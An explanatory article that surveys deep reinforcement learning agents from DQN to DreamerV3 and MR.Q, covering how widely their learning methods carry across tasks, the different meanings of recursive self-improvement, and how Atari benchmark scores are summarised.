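# How general deep reinforcement learning agents are across tasks, and what that shows about self-improving AI

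## Reinforcement learning, kinds of generality, and self-improvement

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number as a reward after each one, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more, without ever being shown the right action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, makes some or all of the decisions. The approach became widely known in 2015, when the London laboratory DeepMind published an agent design that learned to play dozens of Atari video games. Researchers have since used it for board games, robots and the training of language models.

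How widely a single learning method works is a technical question that also bears on an argument about the future of AI, which flared up in 2017 over the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The argument is that if one method can learn so many things, perhaps it can also learn to build better AI, and so improve itself. This depends heavily on what "general" and "self-improvement" mean, and writers use both terms in several senses.

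### The learning loop in one small game

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, use a game on a five-by-five board. The agent, the program that learns, stands on one square and can move north, south, east or west. If it tries to move off the edge, it stays where it is and loses one point. Any move from square A, in the top row, earns 10 points and sends the agent to the bottom of the same column. Any move from square B, also in the top row, earns 5 points and sends it two squares down. Every other move earns nothing.

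The agent interacts in a loop with its environment, which is everything outside the agent. The agent receives an observation, here the square it stands on, and picks an action, here one of the four moves. The environment then produces a reward and a new observation. The agent's rule for picking actions from observations is its policy. A policy can be as simple as choosing among the four moves with equal probability on every square.

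What the agent tries to maximise is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the return:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in the top left corner, next to A. It bumps into the wall, steps east onto A, and moves once more, and then play stops. The rewards are −1, 0 and 10, so the return is −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. Without the bump, the return would have been 9, because the agent would have avoided the 1-point penalty and received the 10 points one step sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, and an agent in the corner would have no reason to walk to A.

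The value of a square is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Under the random policy, A has a value of 8.8 and B a value of 5.3. A is worth less than its 10-point reward because it sends the agent to the bottom edge, where random moves often hit the wall. B is worth slightly more than its 5-point reward because it sends the agent to the middle of the board, within reach of another large reward. A policy that always goes straight back up to A collects 10 points every five moves. This raises the value of A to 10 / (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4, which is the highest any policy can achieve on this board.

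Learning takes the agent from the first of those policies to something like the second. In one simple procedure, the agent keeps a running average of the returns that followed each move from each square, and picks the move with the highest average more and more often. It also has to try moves that look worse from time to time, or an agent that happened on B early might never find A. The agent can correct its estimate for a square before play ends by using its estimates for the squares around it. This is possible because the value of a square equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next square, a relation known as the Bellman equation. For example, under random play the centre square's four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75, and 0.9 times that is roughly the centre's own value of 0.7.

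Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, outside the agent, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. A task here consists of the environment, reward, observations and available actions. If A subtracted 10 points instead of adding them, the board and the moves would stay the same, but the task would be different, and the policy that did best on the old task would incur the penalty.

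### What the neural network adds

The board has 25 squares and four moves, so a table of 100 averages covers it. A video game can show more different screens than any table could list. Sutton and Barto handle large problems by replacing the table with a function that has fewer adjustable numbers than there are situations, and tuning those numbers until the outputs match the returns that the agent observes. A deep network is one such function. It takes in pixels and outputs a value or a probability for each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the role of deep networks in the field as letting RL scale beyond small tables.

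Besides saving storage, a network uses the same weights (its adjustable numbers) to produce the output for every screen, so a correction after one screen also shifts the output for similar screens, including some the agent has never met. The loop is the same as on the small board, so the agent's actions still influence the data it will see later, an awkward feature that Bista stresses. A policy that never enters some part of a game collects no experience there, and a network cannot make up for that unless the unvisited part resembles something familiar.

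### Three claims in the word "general"

People who call deep RL general usually mean something wider than a network coping with new screens of one game, though that is generalisation in a sense. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), separates three claims that are often conflated. Algorithm reuse means that the same learning procedure, with the same settings, trains a new network for each task. With shared weights, a single trained network performs many tasks. Transfer means performance on tasks absent from training, either at once or after a little practice.

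DeepMind's AlphaZero is a striking example of algorithm reuse without shared weights or transfer. It learned to play both chess and Go at a very high level with one algorithm, but its developers supplied the rules of each game and trained a separate network for each from scratch. The chess network has never been trained on Go, and it couldn't play Go without being rebuilt, because it takes in an eight-by-eight board and outputs chess moves.

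This last failure is sometimes only a mismatch of inputs and outputs, but compatible inputs and outputs do not guarantee transfer. On the small board with the sign of A's reward reversed, they match exactly, and the old policy still does the worst possible thing. Luo, Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which Atari agents failed after a change of mode within a single game.

Testing on more tasks does not turn evidence for one of these claims into evidence for another. DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that is the same survey's main recent example of algorithm reuse, handles more than 150 tasks with one configuration but learns a separate policy for each. Sharing weights across tasks does not guarantee transfer either, so a network might play forty games well and be useless at a new one.

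How much transfer a test requires also depends on what the testers held back. A new level usually changes the layout but keeps the controls and rules. A new mode can change the rewards or the opponents. A new game can change all of these at once, but Luo, Li and colleagues warn that an agent may still succeed by using familiar skills, such as navigating or using objects, and that its success may show little about its ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

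### Three things called self-improvement

People use the term "self-improving" even more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that they apply it both to a model that rereads its draft and fixes an error and to an agent that rewrites its own codebase. The abstract for a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, covers agents that rewrite their prompts, pipelines that schedule continual fine-tuning, and robot systems that patch their own controllers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines a self-improving agent as one that uses signals from its own activity to make durable changes to its components, a definition that includes the learner on the five-by-five board.

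A little notation from Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, helps to pull the cases apart. Let x stand for what the learner has acquired, such as its policy and value estimates. Let φ (phi) stand for the process that improves x: the rules for gathering experience, scoring it and turning it into updates. With D for the latest experience, a round of learning can do two things:

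new x = U(x, D), carried out according to φ

new φ = R(φ, x, D)

U is the operation that updates the learner, and R is whatever revises the process.

**A policy gets better with practice.** In ordinary RL, only the upper line runs, and φ stays fixed. On the small board, the agent keeps updating its averages, but the way it averages, the value of γ and the schedule on which odd moves become rarer stay the same. None of its four moves can change them. As the odd moves die out, practice can raise the value of A from 8.8 towards 24.4, but no further. The agent would learn a different board in exactly the same way.

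Any working RL agent improves in this sense, so nobody disputes that it happens. But it is very little evidence about whether AI could build better AI, because the agent gets better at one task while its learning method stays as the designers built it.

Self-play makes it harder to see the difference between better behaviour and a better learning procedure. A Go program that trains against itself meets a stronger opponent each time it improves, and each version generates better training data for the next. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review centred on robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) credit loops of this general kind with improving behaviour and helping the next learner, but not with improving the learning procedure, since the method for producing and using the data never changes.

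**A system improves its learning procedure.** Here φ changes. Luo, Bai and colleagues give the example of a robot hand learning to grip. RL improves the hand's behaviour by tuning its grip under a fixed penalty for slipping, but more practice never changes that penalty. A search that revises the penalty changes how the robot learns.

To test whether such a revision helped, an experimenter starts two learners from the same state, gives them the same amount of practice, one under the old procedure and one under the new, and compares how well each ends up. Han and colleagues distinguish revising a training process from improving it, because a system can rewrite its own training process and make it worse. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar distinction in 2015. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the lowest level of Yampolskiy's scheme as self-modification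 that need not improve anything, such as a computer virus that keeps altering its own code.

In recursive self-improvement, each gain helps to produce the next. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help to design more capable successors. The part of the system that matters now is the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, which *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) calls the improver.

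Luo, Bai and colleagues set two conditions for recursion. Suppose a program tunes the learning settings of other agents across fifty games and keeps notes on which settings fixed which failures. The first condition is that the notes make it a better tuner. On games it has not seen, new agents must learn better with the settings it proposes using the notes than with the settings it would have proposed without them. The second condition is that the better tuner helps to improve itself. If it uses the notes to rewrite its own tuning method, the new method must outperform both the old one and a rewrite made without the notes. A program that kept finding better settings through an unchanging search would meet neither condition, however good the settings became.

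Han and colleagues call it recursion when a system writes new reward code, keeps it and trains its next policy with it, even if the code generator never changes. Luo, Bai and colleagues would say the same system has improved only its learning procedure. Their stricter usage fits Good's idea better. Good's successors matter because each is better than the last at designing the next, and a fixed generator of reward code doesn't get better at designing its successor.

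*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that self-improvement could take place across a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment, provided that the gains from one cycle increase the capacity for further gains. It therefore does not require a single program that edits its own source code.

### From breadth to self-improvement

AI research can be described in terms of observations, actions and rewards, like the five-by-five board. The observations would be code and experimental results, the actions would be edits and new training runs, and the reward would be some score for the resulting AI system. If one method can learn many tasks, is improving AI likely to be one of them?

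Whether reinforcement learning could produce a competent AI researcher is a different question for each kind of generality. For algorithm reuse, the question is whether people could do it by building the research environment, choosing the score and training a fresh network. For shared weights, it is whether one network could hold that skill alongside its others. For transfer, it is whether an agent trained on quite different things could take up AI research with little or no practice. Success in any of these ways would initially produce a system that can improve some AI, but those improvements might not make the system better at the next round of research.

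## One algorithm retrained for each task

Every RL algorithm has settings, called hyperparameters, that a person fixes before training starts. They include the discount rate γ, how often the agent tries a random move, and the learning rate, which controls how far each correction shifts the network's weights. Values that suit one kind of task often fail on another. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard settings of two common algorithms, Rainbow for Atari games and TD3 for simulated robots. TD3's learning rate is 16 times higher, and Rainbow begins with 20,000 random steps, compared with 1,000 for TD3. A researcher moving from games to robots would usually have switched algorithms or searched for new values by trial and error.

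From 2015 onwards, a series of designs reduced the number of things people had to set per task, but they all still trained a new network for each task.

### DQN

Before 2015, RL worked mainly on problems with few variables, or where an engineer could write code to pick out the features that mattered, such as the position of a ball. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) made that code unnecessary by learning from only the screen pixels and the game score. DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and hyperparameters for 49 Atari 2600 games.

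The network takes in the last few frames, which together make up the situation s, and outputs a number Q(s, a) for every joystick action a. Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking that action and then playing as well as possible. DQN usually takes the action with the highest number and occasionally takes a random one. After each action it stores the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

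(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

The max picks the best action a′ in the next situation, so r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) is another estimate of the same return, made one step later and with one real reward already counted. This is the Bellman equation from the small board, used as a training target. Suppose the network gives "move left" a value of 5 in the brick-breaking game Breakout. The move earns 1 point, the best action afterwards has a value of 6, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, the error is 1.94, and the loss is about 3.8. Training adjusts the weights slightly to move the output for that action from 5 towards 6.94.

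Training a network on game frames in order tends to go wrong, partly because successive frames are nearly identical. The network keeps adjusting to whatever is on the screen and loses what it learned earlier. DQN keeps a large memory of past steps and trains on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN played far worse without replay.

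The target can also make training unstable. If it is computed from the same weights that training is changing, an update that raises Q(s, a) often raises Q(s′, a′) as well, which raises the target and can lead to further increases in both estimates. DQN therefore computes the target with an older copy of the network, called the target network, and refreshes that copy only once every several thousand updates.

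Scores also differ enormously between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while scores in other games rise by hundreds or thousands at a time, and a learning rate that suits one would not work for the other. DQN limits every reward to between −1 and 1. This reward clipping lets one learning rate serve all the games, but it can change which policy is best. On the small board, A gives 10 points and the agent can return to it every five moves, while B gives 5 and the agent can return every three. With γ = 0.9, A is the better square to keep visiting. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, which makes B better because the agent can collect its reward more often.

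DeepMind scored DQN on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. DQN scored above 75% on more than half of the games. In Breakout, after about 600 games, it found the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel up one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind the bricks. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than random play. The player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before earning any reward, and random joystick moves almost never get that far. The stored rewards were therefore nearly all zero, so the network had almost nothing to learn from. DQN also scored below 10% on Private Eye, Gravitar, Frostbite and Asteroids.

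### Agent57

Over the next few years researchers raised the average Atari score many times over, but much of the gain came from games that agents could already play. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), a post announcing the DeepMind agent of that name, lists four games on which every earlier deep RL agent had failed: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. The standard benchmark had 57 games by then, and R2D2, a descendant of DQN with a short-term memory and many copies playing in parallel, beat the human reference score on 52 of them.

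Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are hard because an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first reward. Skiing and Solaris are hard because rewards come long after the actions that caused them. In Skiing, the player skis downhill through gates and gets a five-second penalty for each one missed, but the game gives its reward only at the bottom. An agent that misses the first gate has to connect that mistake with a slightly lower reward at the end of the run.

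The discount rate, γ, explains some of this. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away gets a weight of about 0.00004, and with γ = 0.9999 it gets about 0.9. In the full *Agent57* paper, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report that R2D2 beat the human score on Skiing once they raised γ to 0.9999, but that the same setting made it unstable across the full set of games. No single value worked for all the games, so a person would still have had to set γ for each one.

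Agent57 learns 32 policies for each game at once. Each has its own γ, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own weight β (beta) on novelty. The policy tries to maximise

game reward + β × novelty reward

where the agent generates the novelty reward itself. One part of that reward is high when the current situation differs from those earlier in the same game, and it fades quickly as the game goes on. The agent multiplies it by a factor between 1 and 5 that is higher for situations that have been rare over the whole of training. A policy with β = 0 only tries to score. One with a high β wanders into unfamiliar places even when the game pays nothing for it, which is how the agent comes across the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

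Agent57's predecessor, Never Give Up, already had such a family of policies, but a single network estimated their values from the mixed rewards. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues show what can go wrong with a toy task. A coin lies somewhere in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, and touching it ends the episode. The best scoring policy walks straight to the coin, and the most curious policy avoids it so as to visit more squares. As the researchers raised the weight on novelty, Never Give Up got worse at fetching the coin. Agent57 uses one network for the game reward and another for the novelty reward, and adds their outputs:

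Q = Q(game) + β × Q(novelty)

This solved the problem in the toy room. It also raised the agent's score in Surround, an Atari game with a similar conflict, from the level of random play to nearly the best possible.

The other addition is a controller that decides which of the 32 policies to use. Each copy of the agent picks one at the start of a game, plays the whole game with it and records the score. The controller favours policies that have scored well recently, but during training it picks at random half the time. It uses only the last 160 games because the policies keep changing as the network learns. In Skiing, the controller soon settled on a high γ. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it started with exploratory, short-sighted policies and later moved to ones that concentrated on the score.

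Agent57 was the first deep RL agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 games. It beat that score on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor, MEME, that needs far less practice. On Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 points after a billion frames, less than half the human reference score, while MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames.

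Agent57 performed evenly across games, but this lowered its best scores somewhat. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added the controller to R2D2 without the novelty rewards, the resulting agent had a higher average than Agent57 but beat the human score on only 54 games. DeepMind's MuZero also had a higher average and scored more than 27,000% on Beam Rider, but it did no better than random on Venture.

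Agent57's controller is a partial exception to the rule that training doesn't change how an agent learns. It lets Agent57 adjust its own discount rate and the weight it gives to novelty during training, which the agent on the small board could not do. But the controller can only choose among 32 pairs of values set by its designers, and its method of choosing never changes.

### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

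Good play in Go or chess depends on looking ahead. DeepMind's Go programs look ahead when they choose a move, but DQN and Agent57 do not. AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero followed in a paper published in 2017. Its designers gave it the rules, and it started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

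Its network takes in a board position and outputs two things: a probability p for each legal move, and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Before each move the program runs a search, exploring possible continuations from the current position many times over. On each pass it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c·P(s, a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of passes that went through move a, P(s, a) is the network's probability for that move, N(s) and N(s, a) count visits to the position and to the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with high probabilities and few visits, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the averages along the path. After hundreds of passes, most of the visits have gone to the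 moves with the best average results.

The program then plays a move, choosing mostly by visit count, and continues to the end of the game. Training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p

where z is the final result and π (pi) is the share of visits that each move received. The first part makes v a better forecast of the winner. The second pulls the network's first guess towards the conclusion that the search reached after looking ahead. The next search then starts from better guesses and reaches better conclusions, which become the next targets.

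AlphaZero, released later in 2017, extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its training data by using rotations and mirror images of Go positions, which are equivalent to the originals. Chess lacks that symmetry, so AlphaZero didn't do this. It used the same hyperparameters for all three games, except for some exploration noise that its designers scaled to the typical number of legal moves. Earlier chess and shogi programs had relied on evaluation rules specific to each game, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games. AlphaZero beat the strongest of them, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and it beat AlphaGo Zero in Go. In chess, it examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning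 Algorithm* (2017).

To look ahead, AlphaZero still needs the rules of each game, in the form of a program that returns the exact position after any move. Someone has to write that program for each game, and for most tasks outside board games nobody can. MuZero learns a substitute. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network that turns the observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The network can also output move probabilities and a value from any hidden state. MuZero runs the same kind of search as AlphaZero over these predicted states.

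During training, MuZero takes a sequence of actions it actually took, runs its model through the same sequence, and corrects the model's predictions of rewards, values and move probabilities. The hidden state only has to contain the information needed to make those predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a new record for the average Atari score. It could handle both board games, where DQN's descendants were weak, and video games, where AlphaZero could not run. Its settings differed, though, with 800 passes of search per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It also had no special method for exploring, and it beat the human reference score on 51 of the 57 Atari games, fewer than R2D2 and well below Agent57, which beat the human score on all 57.

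### DreamerV3

These agents mostly played games with a fixed set of actions. Robot control needs continuous actions, such as how much force to apply at each joint, and researchers generally used other algorithms for it. DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, handles both with one set of learning hyperparameters. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested it on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). *Nature* published the journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in April 2025.

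DreamerV3 learns a world model, a predictor of how the environment responds to actions, and does most of its training inside it. An encoder compresses each observation into a small set of codes, z. A sequence model keeps a memory, h, of what has happened so far. Another part of the network predicts z from h alone, before the new observation arrives. Further parts use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the original image. Once the predictions are good enough, the agent can train for a while without the environment. It feeds an action into the model, takes the predicted codes as the next situation, reads off the predicted reward, and repeats.

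The loss for the world model has three parts:

L = L(prediction) + L(dynamics) + 0.1 × L(representation)

The prediction part covers the images, rewards and episode endings. The dynamics part moves the guess for z towards the codes that the encoder produced. The representation part gently moves the codes towards the guess, so that the encoder learns to produce more predictable codes. If this went too far, the codes would become perfectly predictable because they contained no information. DreamerV3 therefore switches off the last two parts whenever the mismatch between the guess and the codes is already small.

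Earlier world models needed a different weight on the representation part for different kinds of image. A 3D scene is full of detail that does not matter, so a strong push towards simple codes helps. In an Atari game, the ball may be only a few pixels, and the same push could erase it. Hafner and colleagues found that a low weight combined with the switch-off worked for both, so the weight no longer had to be changed between them.

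#### Learning in imagined sequences

Two more networks learn from the model's predictions. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the return from each situation. Training starts from a moment in the agent's stored experience. From there the actor plays forward for about 16 steps inside the world model. The agent then works backwards through the imagined steps to calculate the return R at each one:

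R(t) = r(t) + γ·c(t)·[(1 − λ)·v(t) + λ·R(t+1)]

In this formula, r is the predicted reward, c is the prediction of whether the episode continues, and v is the critic's estimate. λ (lambda) sets how much weight the critic's estimate gets relative to the imagined rewards further ahead. Here λ is 0.95, so the imagined rewards dominate, and the critic mainly accounts for rewards beyond the last imagined step. The actor then becomes more likely to take actions whose returns exceeded the critic's estimate. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples each action directly from the actor, without the search that MuZero uses.

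#### The normalisations

Rewards, observations and returns can be thousands of times larger in one task than in another, and DreamerV3 has several ways to cope with this. One is a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9, and it hardly changes numbers close to zero. DreamerV3 applies it to observations that are lists of numbers, such as joint angles. Unlike DQN's clipping, symlog keeps large numbers distinguishable from very large ones.

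The network predicts rewards and returns by spreading probability over a row of fixed values, which are close together near zero and farther apart away from it. Suppose two neighbouring values are 1.72 and 6.39 and the true return is 3. The training target puts 73% on the lower value and 27% on the higher, because that mixture averages 3. Hafner and colleagues call this twohot encoding. The network learns to match these percentages, so the size of each correction no longer depends on the size of the return. The agent still gets its prediction in the original units, so it can still tell which of two options is worth more.

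The actor needs a different adjustment. It receives a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which encourages exploration. In a game with returns in the thousands, a fixed bonus would be too small to matter. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but never by less than 1. The lower limit is for tasks with rare rewards, where almost all returns are close to zero and dividing by a tiny gap would magnify noise until it outweighed the bonus.

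Hafner and colleagues tested these techniques by removing them one at a time on 14 tasks. Each removal lowered average performance, although any one technique might matter on only some of the tasks. They also found that DreamerV3 depended more on learning to reconstruct its observations than on learning to predict rewards and values. Information about the environment, which was available even when the agent scored nothing, did most to shape its internal codes.

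#### Results against specialists

Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 mainly with algorithms that other researchers had designed or tuned for the benchmark in question.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Replay ratio | DreamerV3 | Strong rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames (median, human-normalised) | 57 | 32 | 830% | MuZero: 693% |
| Atari, 400,000 frames (mean, human-normalised) | 26 | 128 | 125% | EfficientZero: 190%, with altered game settings |
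| ProcGen, games with randomly generated levels | 16 | 64 | 66.0 | PPG: 64.9 |
| DMLab, 3D mazes and puzzles (human-normalised, capped) | 30 | 32 | 71.4% | IMPALA: 66.3% with 10 times the practice; R2D2+: 85.4% with 100 times |
| Simulated control from joint readings | 18 | 512 | 871 | DMPO: 801 |
| Simulated control from images | 20 | 512 | 861 | DrQ-v2: 770 |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tests | 23 | 1,024 | 66% | Boot DQN: 60% |
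| Minecraft, reward per episode | 1 | 32 | 9.1 | IMPALA: 7.1 |

The replay ratio is the number of stored steps the agent trains on for each new step in the environment. Hafner and colleagues set it for each benchmark according to how much practice the benchmark allows, and it varies 32-fold. They also used a network of 12 million weights for the two control benchmarks and one of 200 million elsewhere, though they report that the small network did as well as the large one on control. "A single configuration" therefore means that the learning settings were fixed, while the researchers still chose the amount of computation for each benchmark by hand. Far fewer settings differ between these benchmarks than between Rainbow and TD3.

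DreamerV3 has good average scores, but it does much worse than other algorithms on some tasks. It scored 8.6 on the ProcGen game Bigfish, where PPG scored 31.3, and about 37,000 on Beam Rider, where MuZero scored about 201,000. In Deep Sea, a BSuite test, the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence of correct moves. DreamerV3 scored zero on it, while Boot DQN, an algorithm built for exploration, got a perfect score.

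DreamerV3 also fell short of the human reference score in five games where Agent57 had exceeded that score: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Skiing. In Skiing it did worse than random play. However, DreamerV3 trained on only 200 million frames, an ordinary amount, and Agent57 needed 390 times as many to beat the human score in Skiing. The comparison shows that DreamerV3's settings don't reach human scores in these games with that much training, but it doesn't show how DreamerV3 would do with as much training as Agent57 had.

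#### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known result comes from Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a world made of blocks. To find a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone for a better one, smelt iron for a better one still, and dig deep underground. Every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world. An expert needs 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, according to Scientific American (2025).

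Earlier agents had needed human help to get that far. VPT, for example, first learned from recordings of people playing and then trained with RL on 720 graphics processors for nine days. DreamerV3 trained for nine days on one graphics processor, without recordings and with its default settings. Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond during training. They also trained agents with three other algorithms, and none of those agents found any.

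Finding a diamond once doesn't show that an agent can do it reliably, though. At the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. Episodes last up to 30 minutes, so one diamond can take more than 100 hours of play.

The task was also made easier for the agent. It earned a point the first time it reached each of 12 milestones, starting with a log, a plank and a stick, so it didn't have to learn the whole sequence from a single reward at the end. It could craft an item with one action, where a human player has to use a menu, and the researchers made blocks easier to break. None of this told the agent how to find a diamond, but it means that "from scratch" refers only to learning without human demonstrations, not to learning without help from the task's design.

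The next version, Dreamer 4, dropped some of this help but brought back another kind. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports testing it with ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, including in the crafting menus, so an experienced player needs about 24,000 actions to get a diamond. Dreamer 4 learned entirely from the VPT dataset's recordings of human players, which the researchers labelled with rewards for 20 tasks. They did not let it practise in the game because trial and error with a half-trained policy would be unsafe or impractical on a real robot. During the test, a fixed sequence of prompts determined which task the agent attempted next.

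### MR.Q

DreamerV3 might work across many tasks because it practises in imagined sequences, or because of the internal representations its network has to develop to predict its environment. Fujimoto and colleagues at Meta tested the second explanation with MR.Q (2025), an algorithm that learns to predict but never uses its predictions to plan or practise.

MR.Q turns the observation into a list of numbers called features, then combines them with an action to get another list, z. A linear formula uses z to predict the reward, the features of the next observation and whether the episode ends. Training adjusts the features to make these predictions accurate over a few steps. A separate network estimates Q from z with a loss much like DQN's, and another network picks the action. MR.Q uses DreamerV3's twohot encoding for rewards and divides returns by the average size of the rewards it has seen,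 so that one learning rate can work for every task.

Fujimoto and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect good predictive features to help. They prove that if Q is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, learning Q directly, as DQN does, has the same solution as learning a linear model of the environment and then calculating Q from it. In that case, the error in Q is also at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the errors in predicting the reward and the next features, so Q is exact if z predicts both perfectly. The working version of MR.Q departs from these assumptions because a plain weighted sum performed much worse in practice, so the proofs explain the design but don't guarantee the results.

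The results support the idea fairly well. Fujimoto and colleagues ran MR.Q with one set of hyperparameters in 118 environments: the 57 Atari games, 28 simulated control tasks with joint readings as input, the same 28 with images as input, and five walking and running tasks from the Gym collection. MR.Q had the best average on both sets of control tasks. When they removed the prediction training and trained the features with the Q loss alone, the average human-normalised Atari score fell by 78 percentage points.

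MR.Q lost narrowly in Gym to TD7, a specialist in that kind of task. DreamerV3 beat MR.Q on Atari with a network 40 times larger. Fujimoto and colleagues say that MR.Q is not equipped for hard exploration or for tasks where the agent must remember things it can no longer observe. Much of the difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft comes from these demands.

The same experiments are an outside test of DreamerV3. The 18 joint-reading tasks in its own evaluation did not include the simulated dog or humanoid, which have many more joints to coordinate than the other bodies. With its default settings, DreamerV3 failed to learn the dog and humanoid tasks at all, and in Gym it did worse than TD3, an algorithm from 2018. MR.Q probably had an advantage, since its designers could adjust it for these benchmarks but ran the rival algorithms with their default settings. Even so, the results show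 that DreamerV3's use of one configuration for 150 tasks was weaker evidence of how it would do on a new task than it might seem.

Hyperparameters can fit a collection of tasks much as a policy fits a single game. For example, when Fujimoto and colleagues had MR.Q predict only one step ahead, its Gym score rose by 7 points but its Atari score fell by 33, so someone who tested only in Gym would have kept the change.

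### A new network every time

People can now train a published learning algorithm on a new game or simulated robot and often get a competent agent without adjusting the learning settings. In 2015 this worked across Atari games. A decade later it worked across board games, video games and simulated bodies, though no single algorithm was best at all of them, and the algorithms still commonly did poorly on tasks that require long exploration.

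The training procedure carries over from one task to the next. People wrote that procedure, including the rule that turns experience into weight changes. Some researchers have used machine search to find such rules, but none of the agents above learned its own. Skill learned on one task does not transfer to another, and AlphaZero, for example, used separate networks for chess and Go. *Learning to Play* suggests that the design of those networks may still contain some element of general learning, since the same design worked for three games.

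Training a new agent from scratch for each task takes a lot of compute. Hafner and colleagues report that training a DreamerV3 agent on one Atari game takes 7.7 days on one graphics processor, so the full set of 57 games takes about 440 processor-days, with no time saved on later games. They name a single world model shared across many kinds of task as a direction for future work.

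## How breadth is measured, and what people still supply for each task

DreamerV3's median of 830% on Atari summarises 57 separate results. Since games award points so differently, researchers first have to put the results on a common scale. The usual one is the human-normalised score, for which *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) gives this formula:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

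The three terms are the game scores of the agent, random play and a human reference player. If random play earns 200 points, the human earns 1,200 and the agent earns 900, the result is (900 − 200) / (1,200 − 200), or 70%. The result is negative if the agent plays worse than random, and it has no upper limit.

### One number for many games

Suppose an agent gets 4,000%, 300%, 150%, 110%, 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% on eight games. Researchers could summarise these scores in several ways:

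| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 596% | How large is the average score, with huge wins counted in full? |
| Median | 100% | What score does the agent reach in half of the games? |
| Interquartile mean | 105% | How well does it do in the middle half of its results? |
| Capped mean | 76% | How close is it to human level overall, if points above that level don't count? |
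| Games at or above 100% | 4 of 8 | In how many games does it match the human? |

The mean is high because of one game, whose 4,000% score contributes 500 of the 596 points. The other seven games average 110%. The median depends only on the two games in the middle. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, here 150%, 110%, 90% and 70%. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended it because one extreme score cannot change it much and it uses more of the results than the median does.

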